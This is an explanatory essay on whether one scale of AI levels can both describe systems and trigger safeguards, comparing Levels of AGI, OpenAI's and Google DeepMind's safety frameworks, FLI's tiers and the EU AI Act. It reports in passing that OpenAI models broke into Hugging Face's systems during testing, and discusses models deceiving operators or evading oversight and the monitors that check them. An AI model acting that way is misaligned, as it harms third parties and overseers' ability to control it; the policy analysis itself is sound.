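# Whether one AI scale can serve both description and safeguard activation

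## Two uses of a scale of AI levels

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI model GPT-6 Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's safety policy. This finding required OpenAI to protect the model more heavily, both during development and at release. When OpenAI released Astra two days later, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that in his personal opinion it amounted to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can match people at most intellectual work. OpenAI did not officially adopt the AGI label, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and no safeguard depended on it.

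Some scales of AI levels describe how capable, general or autonomous a system is, while others set the point at which a developer or a government must act. Researchers, companies and lawmakers disagree about whether one scale can do both.

### What the Critical finding required

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. None of the six mentions AGI. A model meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can do either of these things:

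- find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks ("zero-day exploits"), at every degree of severity and without human intervention;
- devise and carry out a new strategy of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that meets a High threshold. For a model that meets a Critical threshold, it must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. It must halt further development until it has specified which safeguards and security controls would meet a Critical standard.

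OpenAI started to act before it was sure whether Astra had Critical capability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule it out. OpenAI paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also cut back network and tool access, strengthened the protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers that would let anyone who stole them run the model) and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at roughly 20 percent of the computing power that the monitored models use. Some of the summer's delays had a different cause. A two-week pause in training followed an incident in which other OpenAI models, during testing,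 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence for a positive finding, which it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026). The most telling tests, described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), used real software. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used browser and some standard research tools. After that they could intervene only for safety and to check results, and could not suggest ideas. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the browser version it attacked turned out to lack some of the normal protections. The experts asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra needed less than 12 hours in total to produce a working attack on a hardened operating system.

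Results from outside testing were more mixed. Irregular, a security lab, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, against 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The scores were therefore not decisive by themselves, and they did not need to be, because under the framework OpenAI decides on the evidence as a whole.

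Because of this finding, OpenAI released Astra with added safeguards. It trained the model to resist attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, and in the company's tests Astra refused 91.5 percent of such requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. New monitors check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task partway through. At first, only a small group of testers got access for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI judged these safeguards sufficient to release the model.

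OpenAI paused only the Astra work that fell short of the new requirements, and let that work resume once it complied. Whether this satisfies the halt clause depends on whether the safeguards OpenAI described for Astra count as the "Critical standard" that the clause calls for. In April 2025, the company expected to update the framework before any model reached this point. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company was still rewriting the framework in mid-August 2026.

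The Preparedness Framework is a developer safety policy, a document in which a company names the capabilities that would make its models severely dangerous, explains how it will test for them and commits to safeguards if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers. Two other policies come up constantly in the debate. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced the term AI Safety Level (ASL) in its Responsible Scaling Policy and now uses it to name a set of safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Companies wrote these policies voluntarily, but lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out.

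### Description and safeguard activation

Calling Astra AGI describes how the model compares with people and other AI systems. Someone can accept or reject that description without doing anything differently. A descriptive scale is an ordered set of such descriptions, called levels, that creates no duty to act.

The Critical finding is a case of safeguard activation, which is based on thresholds. A threshold is a condition, set in advance, that activates a safeguard or a duty once a system meets it or once nobody can any longer rule out that it does. OpenAI took its August measures for the second reason. A safeguard is a measure that lowers risk, such as securing a model's weights, restricting its use or delaying its release. A duty is anything a developer, deployer or government must do once a system reaches the threshold, under a law, a contract or the organization's own policy.

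Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, similarly separate a threshold's metric, the quantity that defines it, from its function, the decision it serves. They compare three metrics. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is easy to measure early but tracks risk poorly, so they would use it only as a first filter. The EU's AI Act uses it in roughly this way, applying closer scrutiny to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Capabilities track risk better, and Koessler and colleagues would let them trigger safeguards. Direct estimates of risk would be the best guide in theory but are still too unreliable to base decisions on. In these terms, the dispute over a single scale is largely about whether one metric can serve two functions.

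### Capability, deployment, generality and autonomy

Capability is what a system can do when someone tries seriously to get its best performance. OpenAI measures it with the model's strongest settings, the best supporting software OpenAI has, and a version of the model that rarely refuses. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because someone may later find a way to get better performance.

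Deployment means putting a system to use, whether with the public, with selected customers or inside the company that built it. The terms of deployment can hide a capability from users almost completely. Under its ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4 percent of test tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, a demonstration that a flaw is open to attack. The same model completed 92 percent under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access program for defensive security work.

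Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard of performance. A system can be highly capable in one area without being general. OpenAI placed Astra at Critical in cybersecurity but only at High in biology and chemistry. The High rating was a precaution, as the model had passed the preset score on three of four tests, two of which may have become too easy to be informative. In AI self-improvement, Astra did not reach even the High threshold. On one test in that area, it solved 78 percent of a set of real bugs from OpenAI's research that had each taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix, but OpenAI still judged the result to be below its mark.

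Autonomy is how much a system does without human direction or approval, and an autonomy level is a step on a scale that measures this. The word covers both what a system is able to do alone and what people permit it to do alone. The browser test measured Astra's ability, since the experts gave it no guidance. OpenAI's monitors limit its permission. In some products, when a monitor pauses a task, the user has to review the model's actions before the task can continue. A company can change that permission quickly, without retraining the model.

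### Definition, owner and evidence standard

Most disagreements about a single scale are about three parts that every scale has. The first is its definition, which has to separate some systems from others. A US executive order of September 2026 adopted the term "Super Intelligence" but defined it to cover everything that "artificial intelligence" already covered. Bello (2026) objects in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* that a word for every AI system cannot mark the point at which more capable systems need closer checks.

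A scale also has an owner, which defines it, decides where a system falls on it and may change the definition. OpenAI owns the Critical threshold. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, its leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators would be the most legitimate owners of risk thresholds, because setting one means deciding how much danger a society will accept.

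The evidence standard sets how much proof a level or threshold requires, of what kind, and from whom. Under OpenAI's framework, every covered model goes through automated tests with preset scores, and the Safety Advisory Group can ask for deeper testing, such as expert attacks or outside evaluations. The standard can also differ within one policy. In August, OpenAI needed only a "cannot rule out" finding to tighten its controls on Astra, but it waited for the browser and operating-system results to decide on the formal designation.

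### Four meanings of "one scale"

People who argue for or against a single scale often have different arrangements in mind. To compare these arrangements, suppose that a research institute tests AI systems on 100 professional tasks, ten of which involve attacking computer networks. A system that passes at least 50 tasks is at level 3, and one that passes at least 75 is at level 4. One system, Larch, passes 70, including nine of the ten attack tasks, so it is at level 3. Two safeguards are available: monitoring user requests, and a stricter one, locking down the weights and serving only vetted customers.

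Using one scale for both purposes can mean that reaching a level itself activates a duty. For example, a law might require a lockdown at level 4 and nothing at lower levels. Larch is below level 4, so its developer would have no duty under this law, however well the model did on the attack tasks.

Using one scale for both purposes can also mean applying two decision rules to the same test results. The institute counts passes across all 100 tasks and reports level 3. A regulator looks only at the ten attack tasks and requires a lockdown for any AI that passes at least eight. Larch passed nine, so the lockdown applies.

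A looser arrangement keeps two scales, each with its own definition, and links them with a table. Suppose the table pairs level 3 with the threshold for monitoring and level 4 with the threshold for lockdown. Larch is at level 3, so under the table it would get monitoring. But the table is based on how the two scales usually line up, and Larch may be an exception.

Finally, the scales can be independent, as the AGI label and the Critical threshold were for Astra. The regulator ignores the institute's results and runs its own exercise, a two-week attack on a defended company network. Larch gets in only with a person's help, which does not meet the regulator's threshold, so no duty applies.

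Now suppose the developer improves Larch at bookkeeping and translation. Larch then passes 76 tasks and moves up to level 4. But it still passes nine attack tasks, and it does no better when the regulator repeats the exercise.

| Meaning of "one scale" | Larch at level 3 (70 tasks) | Larch at level 4 (76 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| The level activates the duty | No duty | Lockdown |
| Shared measurement, two rules | Lockdown | Lockdown |
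| Two scales and a table | Monitoring | Lockdown |
| Independent scales | No duty | No duty |

The arrangements also respond differently when the institute changes its definition. Suppose it decides that level 4 was too easy to reach and raises the threshold from 75 tasks to 80, which returns the improved Larch to level 3. If the level activates the duty, the lockdown ends, although the institute may have wanted only a more accurate description. With a table of correspondences, the requirement drops to monitoring unless somebody also revises the table. Under a shared measurement, the lockdown stays because the regulator's rule never used the total. With independent scales, the regulator has no reason to notice the change.

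## What the Levels of AGI paper says about risk and deployment

Google DeepMind has published a descriptive scale of AI levels and a separate set of safety thresholds. The scale came first, in a 2023 paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, published in 2024. *Position: Levels of AGI* proposed the scale as a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress toward AGI. The scale is relevant to safeguard activation because it is meant to help assess risks.

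### Performance and generality

The scale rates AI systems on generality and on performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people. From Level 2 upward, the scale compares systems with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, it compares a system's English writing only with that of people literate and fluent in English. The examples below date from 2023.

| Level | Performance standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
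|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Online crowds of human workers |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
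| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | The game-playing systems Deep Blue and AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None yet (artificial superintelligence) |

The name of Level 4 depends on the version of the paper. The June 2024 version has "Virtuoso", and a newer one has "Exceptional".

To earn a general rating, a system must reach the standard on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some. In September 2023, the best language models were Competent at writing short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so Morris and colleagues put them at Level 1. They suggest that developers publish each model's mix of strengths, because a single rating doesn't show it.

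Six principles guided the design. According to these, a definition of AGI should:

- rate what a system can do, whatever mechanism produces the result;
- take account of both generality and performance;
- require cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones;
- rate a system's potential, whether or not anyone has deployed it;
- use realistic tasks that people value, even if these are hard to score;
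- mark stages on the path to AGI, in the way that the levels of driving automation do for cars, instead of a single endpoint.

The last principle in "Levels of AGI" calls for each level to come with its own tests, a list of the risks it introduces, and the resulting changes in how people work with AI. Risk was therefore part of the plan from the start, although only performance and generality determine a system's level.

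### Which risks appear at which level

In Section 6 of the paper, Morris and colleagues make a first attempt at the list of risks. Below Expert AGI, they expect most risks to come from human actions, such as accidental or deliberate misuse of AI. At Expert AGI, they expect economic disruption as AI becomes able to replace human labor in more industries. They place most concerns about existential risk at Virtuoso AGI and superintelligence. For instance, a system that outperforms its operators at most things might deceive them to reach a badly specified goal. They also worry that the first country to build a superintelligence could gain a military advantage before diplomats could respond.

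Some risks fall as the level rises. An Expert AGI makes fewer mistakes than a Competent one, so the danger of badly done work shrinks while the danger to jobs grows. This makes it harder to use the levels as thresholds for safeguards. Having a person check every answer guards against mistakes, so it is most useful at the bottom of the scale, and a rule that only added safeguards as the level rose would introduce it too late.

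Morris and colleagues also point out that the order in which a system acquires its skills may matter for safety. Their example is a system that becomes strong in chemical engineering before ethical reasoning. Its level would not show this, because the level depends on how many tasks a system does well and not on which ones. For the same reason, the imaginary Larch's level did not show its skill at attacks.

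Morris and colleagues present their list as unfinished and describe a fuller analysis of the risks at each level as a critical step toward a taxonomy that could guide policy.

### The suggestion to include Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy while Morris and colleagues were working on their paper. That version sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on laboratory biosafety levels. Each ASL paired a set of dangerous capabilities with the measures Anthropic would take to contain them. The leading models of the time were at ASL-2. Morris and colleagues suggest that an AGI benchmark could include test items matched to the ASL capabilities, which "would connect points in our AGI taxonomy to specific risks and mitigations."

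"Levels of AGI" does not explain how its levels would connect to Anthropic's list of dangerous capabilities, and the connection is hard to make. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks, 20 of which test capabilities on that list, and a system must pass 90 percent of the tasks to earn a level. A system that passes 900 ordinary tasks and fails all 20 dangerous ones earns the level. A system that passes 800 ordinary tasks and all 20 dangerous ones scores 820 and misses it, so the less dangerous system gets the higher rating. Anthropic could learn a lot from the 20 results, but it would have to look at them directly, because the level would mislead it.

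The suggestion is also dated, because in October 2024 Anthropic narrowed the term ASL to refer only to safeguards. The test items would now have to match the separate capability thresholds in Anthropic's policy.

Morris and colleagues acknowledge that it is controversial whether a benchmark should test dangerous capabilities. They lean toward including them because most such skills have good uses as well as bad ones. Their scale rates potential, so testers can work in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) without releasing the system first. This makes testing safer, but only if the sandbox contains the system. In 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. Morris and colleagues see a different danger, that malicious actors could use a public benchmark to make their own models better at the dangerous tasks it tests. They leave that problem to further research.

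### Capability and autonomy

A system's capabilities make certain risks possible, but Morris and colleagues argue that risk also depends substantially on the interface, the task, the scenario and the user. They therefore add a separate scale of six autonomy levels, which describes how a person and an AI system divide the work.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | AGI levels that "unlock" it | Example risks |
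|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | None | Existing risks only |
| 1: Tool | The person controls the task and automates routine parts | Possible: Emerging Narrow. Likely: Competent Narrow | Loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only on request | Possible: Competent Narrow. Likely: Expert Narrow, Emerging AGI | Over-trust, radicalization, targeted manipulation |
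| 3: Collaborator | Person and AI set goals and share tasks as equals | Possible: Emerging AGI. Likely: Expert Narrow, Competent AGI | Treating AI as human, rapid societal change |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and the person gives guidance or does sub-tasks | Possible: Virtuoso Narrow. Likely: Expert AGI | Mass job losses, society-wide ennui, a weaker sense that humans are exceptional |
| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Likely: Virtuoso AGI, superintelligence | Misalignment, concentration of power |

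*Levels of AGI* uses "unlock" as a forecast, not a permission. An AGI level unlocks an autonomy level if people could possibly, or would likely, successfully deploy AI at that level of autonomy. General systems tend to unlock autonomy at a lower performance level than narrow ones because their abilities are uneven. An Emerging AGI may be Competent or even Expert at some tasks, and people can give it more freedom on those. GPT-6 Astra's unguided attack on a browser shows how much autonomy a general system can have in a single field.

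Capability does not settle how much autonomy a system should have. Someone learning to drive still needs a car that does not drive itself, however good self-driving cars become. "Levels of AGI" makes the same point about AGI, whose developers might decide not to deploy it autonomously, or might allow it more autonomy in some settings than in others.

The top level of the autonomy scale has a flaw that would matter in a safety rule. "Levels of AGI" says its definition of a fully autonomous AI implies that the system can act in an aligned way (as people intend) without continuous oversight, and that it knows when to consult people. Yet the first risk in the table for such an AI is misalignment. Read strictly, the definition would exclude an unsupervised agent that pursues the wrong goals from Autonomy Level 5, even though safeguards are meant for such systems. A regulator could avoid this by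 defining autonomy only by how much supervision people have removed.

### What the levels do not require

In their introduction, Morris and colleagues expect shared definitions to support mitigation strategies and help give policymakers and regulators clear criteria. But they set no requirements for any level of performance or autonomy. For example, they do not ask developers to lock down a model's weights at Expert AGI or to seek a government's approval at Virtuoso AGI.

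"Levels of AGI" advises developers to document the uneven performance of their models, isolate dangerous tests, and think carefully about how people will interact with a system before deploying it. This advice applies at every level, so a developer could follow all of it without working out which level a model has reached.

The scale in its present form could not easily support duties, because the paper proposes no benchmark or pass mark. If lawmakers required a license for Virtuoso AGI, they could take the level's name and its 99th-percentile threshold from Morris and colleagues, but they would still have to choose the tasks and decide that the danger becomes unacceptable at that threshold. The paper gives no argument for putting the limit there, since its percentiles compare AI with people and do not measure harm.

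### Potential and deployment

The fourth principle in "Levels of AGI" is to rate a system's potential, whether or not anyone has deployed it. According to Section 6, however, risk depends heavily on deployment. The scale therefore seems at first to be a poor guide to risk.

The principle makes sense because if a system had to be in use before it counted as AGI, legal, social and safety obstacles to its use would lower its rating. On 30 September 2026, for instance, Google announced that it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's caution would have lowered Argon's rating on a scale based on deployment, but it makes no difference on a scale based on potential.

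The two positions are compatible if a level is only one input to a risk assessment. Morris and colleagues mostly treat it that way, and they say that considering capability and interaction design together allows better deployment decisions than considering capability alone. But their list of risks by level does not always treat it that way. For example, they expect job losses at the Expert AGI level, but those losses depend on companies using the system. Other risks exist even without deployment, since a thief can steal the weights of an unreleased model and a misaligned model can do damage inside the company that built it.

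The paper's rating of DALL-E 2 shows a similar tension. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. They add that it may be only Competent in practice, since most users do not know how to write prompts that bring out its best work. They conclude that benchmarks should approximate performance in deployment rather than under ideal conditions. That is sensible for telling ordinary users what to expect, but it is hard to reconcile with rating potential. It would also be a mistake in a safety test, where the user to worry about is a determined expert.

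The autonomy table only partly resolves this. It records how a person and an AI system divide the work, but leaves out most of the other factors that Morris and colleagues say affect risk. For example, Astra completed far more exploit tasks under OpenAI's program for defensive security work than under its ordinary safeguards, although a user could give it the same degree of autonomy in both settings. The settings differed in who had access and which requests the safeguards allowed, and the table records neither.

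The table's examples include manipulation and misalignment but also omit cyberattacks and biological weapons, the dangers that safety policies treat as most urgent. An attacker who uses a very capable model only as a consultant, asking one question at a time, might do far more harm than someone who lets a weak model run unsupervised. If the attacker has stolen the model, the autonomy level its developer chose no longer applies. Knowing a system's autonomy level as well as its AGI level would help a regulator, but it would not be enough to choose safeguards.

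### Google DeepMind's separate thresholds

Google DeepMind later used the levels to set the scope of its safety research, but not to decide when to activate safeguards for a particular model. Its 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* plans for systems up to Exceptional AGI, the new name for Level 4, so the methods its researchers develop must be able to handle systems that capable.

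For that, Google DeepMind has its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024 and updated to version 3.1 in April 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability*, reported that 3.1 was still the newest version in late September. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, describe its purpose as staying ahead of risks "as capabilities advance toward AGI." But no threshold in the framework refers to an AGI level.

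Google DeepMind sets a threshold by identifying the main ways a model could cause a severe harm, then defining a Critical Capability Level (CCL) as the minimum set of capabilities the model would need to do so. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains five CCLs, each with a recommended security standard for the model's weights. The standards are based on a scale from RAND, a US research institute.

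| CCL | When a model reaches it | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift 1 | It gives people with low to medium resources enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats to add to expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Cyber uplift 1 | It gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to do the same | Level 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation 1 (exploratory) | It can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, with harm on the same scale | Level 2+ |
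| Machine-learning research, acceleration 1 | People have used it to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | Level 3 |
| Machine-learning research, automation 1 | It can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Level 4 |

The recommendations depend on more than a model's capability. Google DeepMind expects that well-resourced states might want to steal a model that is very good at cyberattacks. It still recommends only Level 2+, which is RAND's second level plus protection against insiders and well-funded non-state attackers. Its reasons are that automated defenses could reduce the damage from a theft and that stricter security would slow innovation, neither of which is measured by a percentile of human performance.

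The two thresholds for AI research show most clearly how far the framework departs from the AGI levels. The automation threshold is the closest to them because it compares a model with skilled people, but it covers only one kind of work at one company and includes cost, which the AGI levels ignore. The acceleration threshold contradicts the fourth principle. A model meets it only after people "have used" it, in effect, to speed up AI development, so an unused model with the same potential would not qualify.

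Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The other, for stealth and situational awareness, applies when a model understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Autonomy in this sense concerns what a model could do against its operators' wishes, whereas Morris and colleagues' table describes how much freedom operators choose to give it. The framework's first version treated autonomy as a separate risk domain, as AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* records. Version 3.1 does not, although assessors still look at agency as an ability that cuts across domains.

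### How the framework handles deployment

The framework assesses potential and deployment in two steps. Google DeepMind first tests whether a model has the capabilities that define a threshold, trying to draw out the performance a real attacker might get. If the model has them, the company then judges how much risk remains in the planned use.

Protecting the weights matters as soon as a model reaches a CCL, because they can be stolen even before Google releases the model. For the misuse thresholds, other measures, such as monitoring users and training the model to refuse dangerous requests, are mandatory only before external release. For the AI-research thresholds, they are also mandatory for high-risk internal use, because a model that helps build its successors can cause harm without any outside user.

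Risk also depends on the scale of a deployment. Google DeepMind considers a small, private release less risky than a public one, and it may skip the full capability assessment before giving a model to a few trusted testers. This answers the question that the autonomy table left open, since two deployments of the same model can require different safeguards even if the model is equally autonomous in both.

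The drawback of this flexibility is that a lot depends on judgment. Google may accept weaker security than it recommends if, for example, other companies protect similar models no better. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new version an improvement but criticizes it for still relying on the company's internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

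General capability helps determine which models Google examines under the framework. According to Rijo, the framework covers models whose general abilities come close to or exceed those of other Google models, so the comparison is with Google's own products rather than with people. When Google updates a model it has already assessed, it uses general benchmarks, among other things, to check whether the model has improved materially. A large improvement can lead to new dangerous-capability tests if it might undermine the earlier finding that the risk was acceptable. The safeguards depend on what Google finds when it examines a model, not on the general score.

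Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) compares the model with the CCLs and TCLs in each risk domain. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Some parts of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved.

### New work on measuring AGI

Google DeepMind has continued to develop its descriptive scale. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) calls the Levels of AGI a first step and tries to supply some of the measurement they lacked. It argues that policymakers will find it difficult to govern the technology well without better evidence of how close AI is to AGI. The paper proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the work in March in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, along with a public competition to build tests of these abilities.

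Endigest, an automated digest of technology companies' blogs, lists ten abilities in the taxonomy, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. By its account, researchers would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a demographically representative sample of people, and see where each system falls in the human range. "Levels of AGI" compared AI only with adults who already had the relevant skill. Most people in a representative sample would do badly on a specialized task such as programming, so a system could rank much higher without having improved. If a duty began at the 90th percentile, changing the comparison group could activate it. Google's CCLs would not change, because none depends on a percentile.

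## Attaching duties to general capability

Google DeepMind keeps its AGI levels separate from its safety thresholds. Others want a developer's duties to depend on its system's general capability. The European Union has partly written this idea into law, and in November 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed a new version of it.

### The case for a single scale

The case for attaching duties to general capability begins with the claim that danger tends to rise with it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), worries about loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. He argues that companies should address all four by slowing the improvement of AI capabilities in general, so that work on preventing the risks has time to keep up.

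In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that developers get most of a model's abilities by training it to predict a very large body of data and then harnessing the intelligence that results, rather than by designing the abilities one at a time. If a single process produces most abilities, the dangerous ones should rise together, and a measure of that process should rise with them. This is only a tendency, and a system can be far more dangerous than its average suggests, as Larch was.

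Supporters of a general threshold can also point out that no list of specific dangers is complete, and that a danger missing from every list activates no safeguards. Google DeepMind, for example, has a threshold for harmful manipulation, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not. Researchers also find it hard to predict new abilities. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's progress curve. A general threshold would apply even to a system whose particular danger nobody had foreseen.

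But a general threshold does not tell a developer what to guard against. A company that knows its model can help someone make a pathogen can train the model to refuse such requests, but if it knows only that the model is very capable, it has to rely on broad measures, such as securing the weights, monitoring all use or waiting. So the gaps in the lists are a good reason to add a general threshold, but they only weakly support replacing the specific ones.

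Finally, a single public measure should be easier to understand and agree on, which matters most for a ban. Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, argues that when governments prohibit a kind of AI, they should define it as crisply as possible, in a way officials can verify and enforce. He favors controls on computing power partly because people can count and audit it with little ambiguity. He expects many gray areas in regulating powerful AI that remains legal, and there he relies on strong institutions instead. His argument therefore supports using a single number to set the outer limit more than to regulate AI below it.

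A measure that is easy to understand may still be hard to apply. Anyone can grasp the idea of a system as good as a human expert, but testers can argue for months about whether a model has reached that point. A computer can calculate perplexity, the measure Pachocki prefers, to several decimal places, but few members of the public could say what the result means.

### The Future of Life Institute's tiers

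The most literal proposal for a single scale is the Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for controls on powerful AI, suggests thinking of AGI as "Autonomous General Intelligence." It would ask whether a system is strong in each of the three qualities:

- Autonomy is strong if the system performs many-step tasks or takes complex actions in the real world without significant human oversight. Self-driving cars and financial trading bots qualify, but GPT-4 does not.
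- Generality is strong if the system has a wide range of uses, performs tasks that nobody specifically trained it for and can learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies, but image generators do not.
- Intelligence is strong if the system matches human experts on the tasks it does best. A general system has to do this across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold qualifies, but GPT-4 does not.

The number of strong qualities, from zero to three, gives the system's risk tier. A fourth tier depends on computing power alone.

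| Tier | Condition | Duties for training | Duties for deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | None | None |
| 1 | Strong in one | None | National authorities audit the system's safety, including by trying to make it misbehave |
| 2 | Strong in two | The company registers with its national authority | Authorities must approve a company assessment showing that the risk of major harm is below a set level |
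| 3 | Strong in all three (AGI) | The authority must approve a safety and security plan in advance | Authorities must certify a formal proof that the system meets its specifications, including controllability and a kill-switch that nobody can remove |
| 4 | More than 10²⁷ operations for training, or more than 10²⁰ per second in use | Ban until an international agreement lifts the cap | The same ban |

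The authorities of every country where people can use the system control its deployment, so a company could need many approvals for one product.

The institute put AlphaFold in Tier 1 because it is better than any person at predicting protein structures but is neither general nor autonomous. It also put GPT-3 in Tier 1, because of its generality. GPT-3 could answer questions and help with simple code, but its answers were often wrong. The institute placed OpenAI's o3, then a new model, in Tier 2 because it was general and could answer science questions at the level of someone with a PhD.

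The count treats every pair of strengths as equally risky. The institute lists MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself to play board games and video games, as an example of both strong generality and strong intelligence, which puts it in Tier 2 with o3. A company would need official approval of its estimate of the risk of major harm before deploying MuZero.

The leading models now exceed Tier 2. GPT-6 Astra is general, performs at expert level in many fields and worked on its browser attack for more than a day without guidance. By the Future of Life Institute's definitions, it would probably be in Tier 3. OpenAI would then have needed a mathematical proof that people could control the model and that it would never resist being turned off. Nobody knows how to prove this about a large neural network. The institute hopes that AI systems will instead write ordinary code that performs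 the same tasks and that people can check, but until that works, Tier 3 amounts to a ban on deploying AGI.

A company must get its training plan approved before it trains a Tier 3 system, when it can only guess how general, intelligent and autonomous the system will be. Tier 4 avoids this guesswork because it is based on computing power, which a company can calculate in advance. However, a system that was trained inefficiently could be in Tier 4 even if it is weak in all three qualities. The institute's scale is therefore really two scales, one based on those qualities and another, at the top, based on computing power.

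The cap may also be too high to restrain today's leading developers. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. They therefore used less than a tenth of the computation the cap allows, and often far less.

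### High-impact capabilities in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act attaches duties to general capability through the term "high-impact capabilities." The Act defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models." A model that has them counts as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, and the company that provides it takes on extra duties. It must:

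- evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale harms that come from the model's high-impact capabilities;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks.

This definition compares models with one another, so the threshold rises whenever the leading models improve. That is useful for monitoring the most advanced models, where unfamiliar dangers are most likely to appear, but less useful for measuring danger, because a model that can help someone build a weapon does not become safer when other models overtake it.

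In practice, the Act also relies on a fixed threshold, presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, and can change the threshold as technology develops.

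A fixed compute threshold has the opposite weakness to the moving definition, because increasingly capable models fit under it as developers learn to get more from each operation. McCandlish's disclosure suggests this is happening quickly. A training run just under 10²⁶ operations is still well above the EU's threshold, but if efficiency keeps improving, some leading models could eventually fall below it. The Commission would then have to designate them individually or lower the threshold.

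The Act's trigger determines which companies must assess their models. To decide which safeguards a model then needs, companies can follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies with the Act. The code's safety chapter lists four risks that every signatory must consider: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

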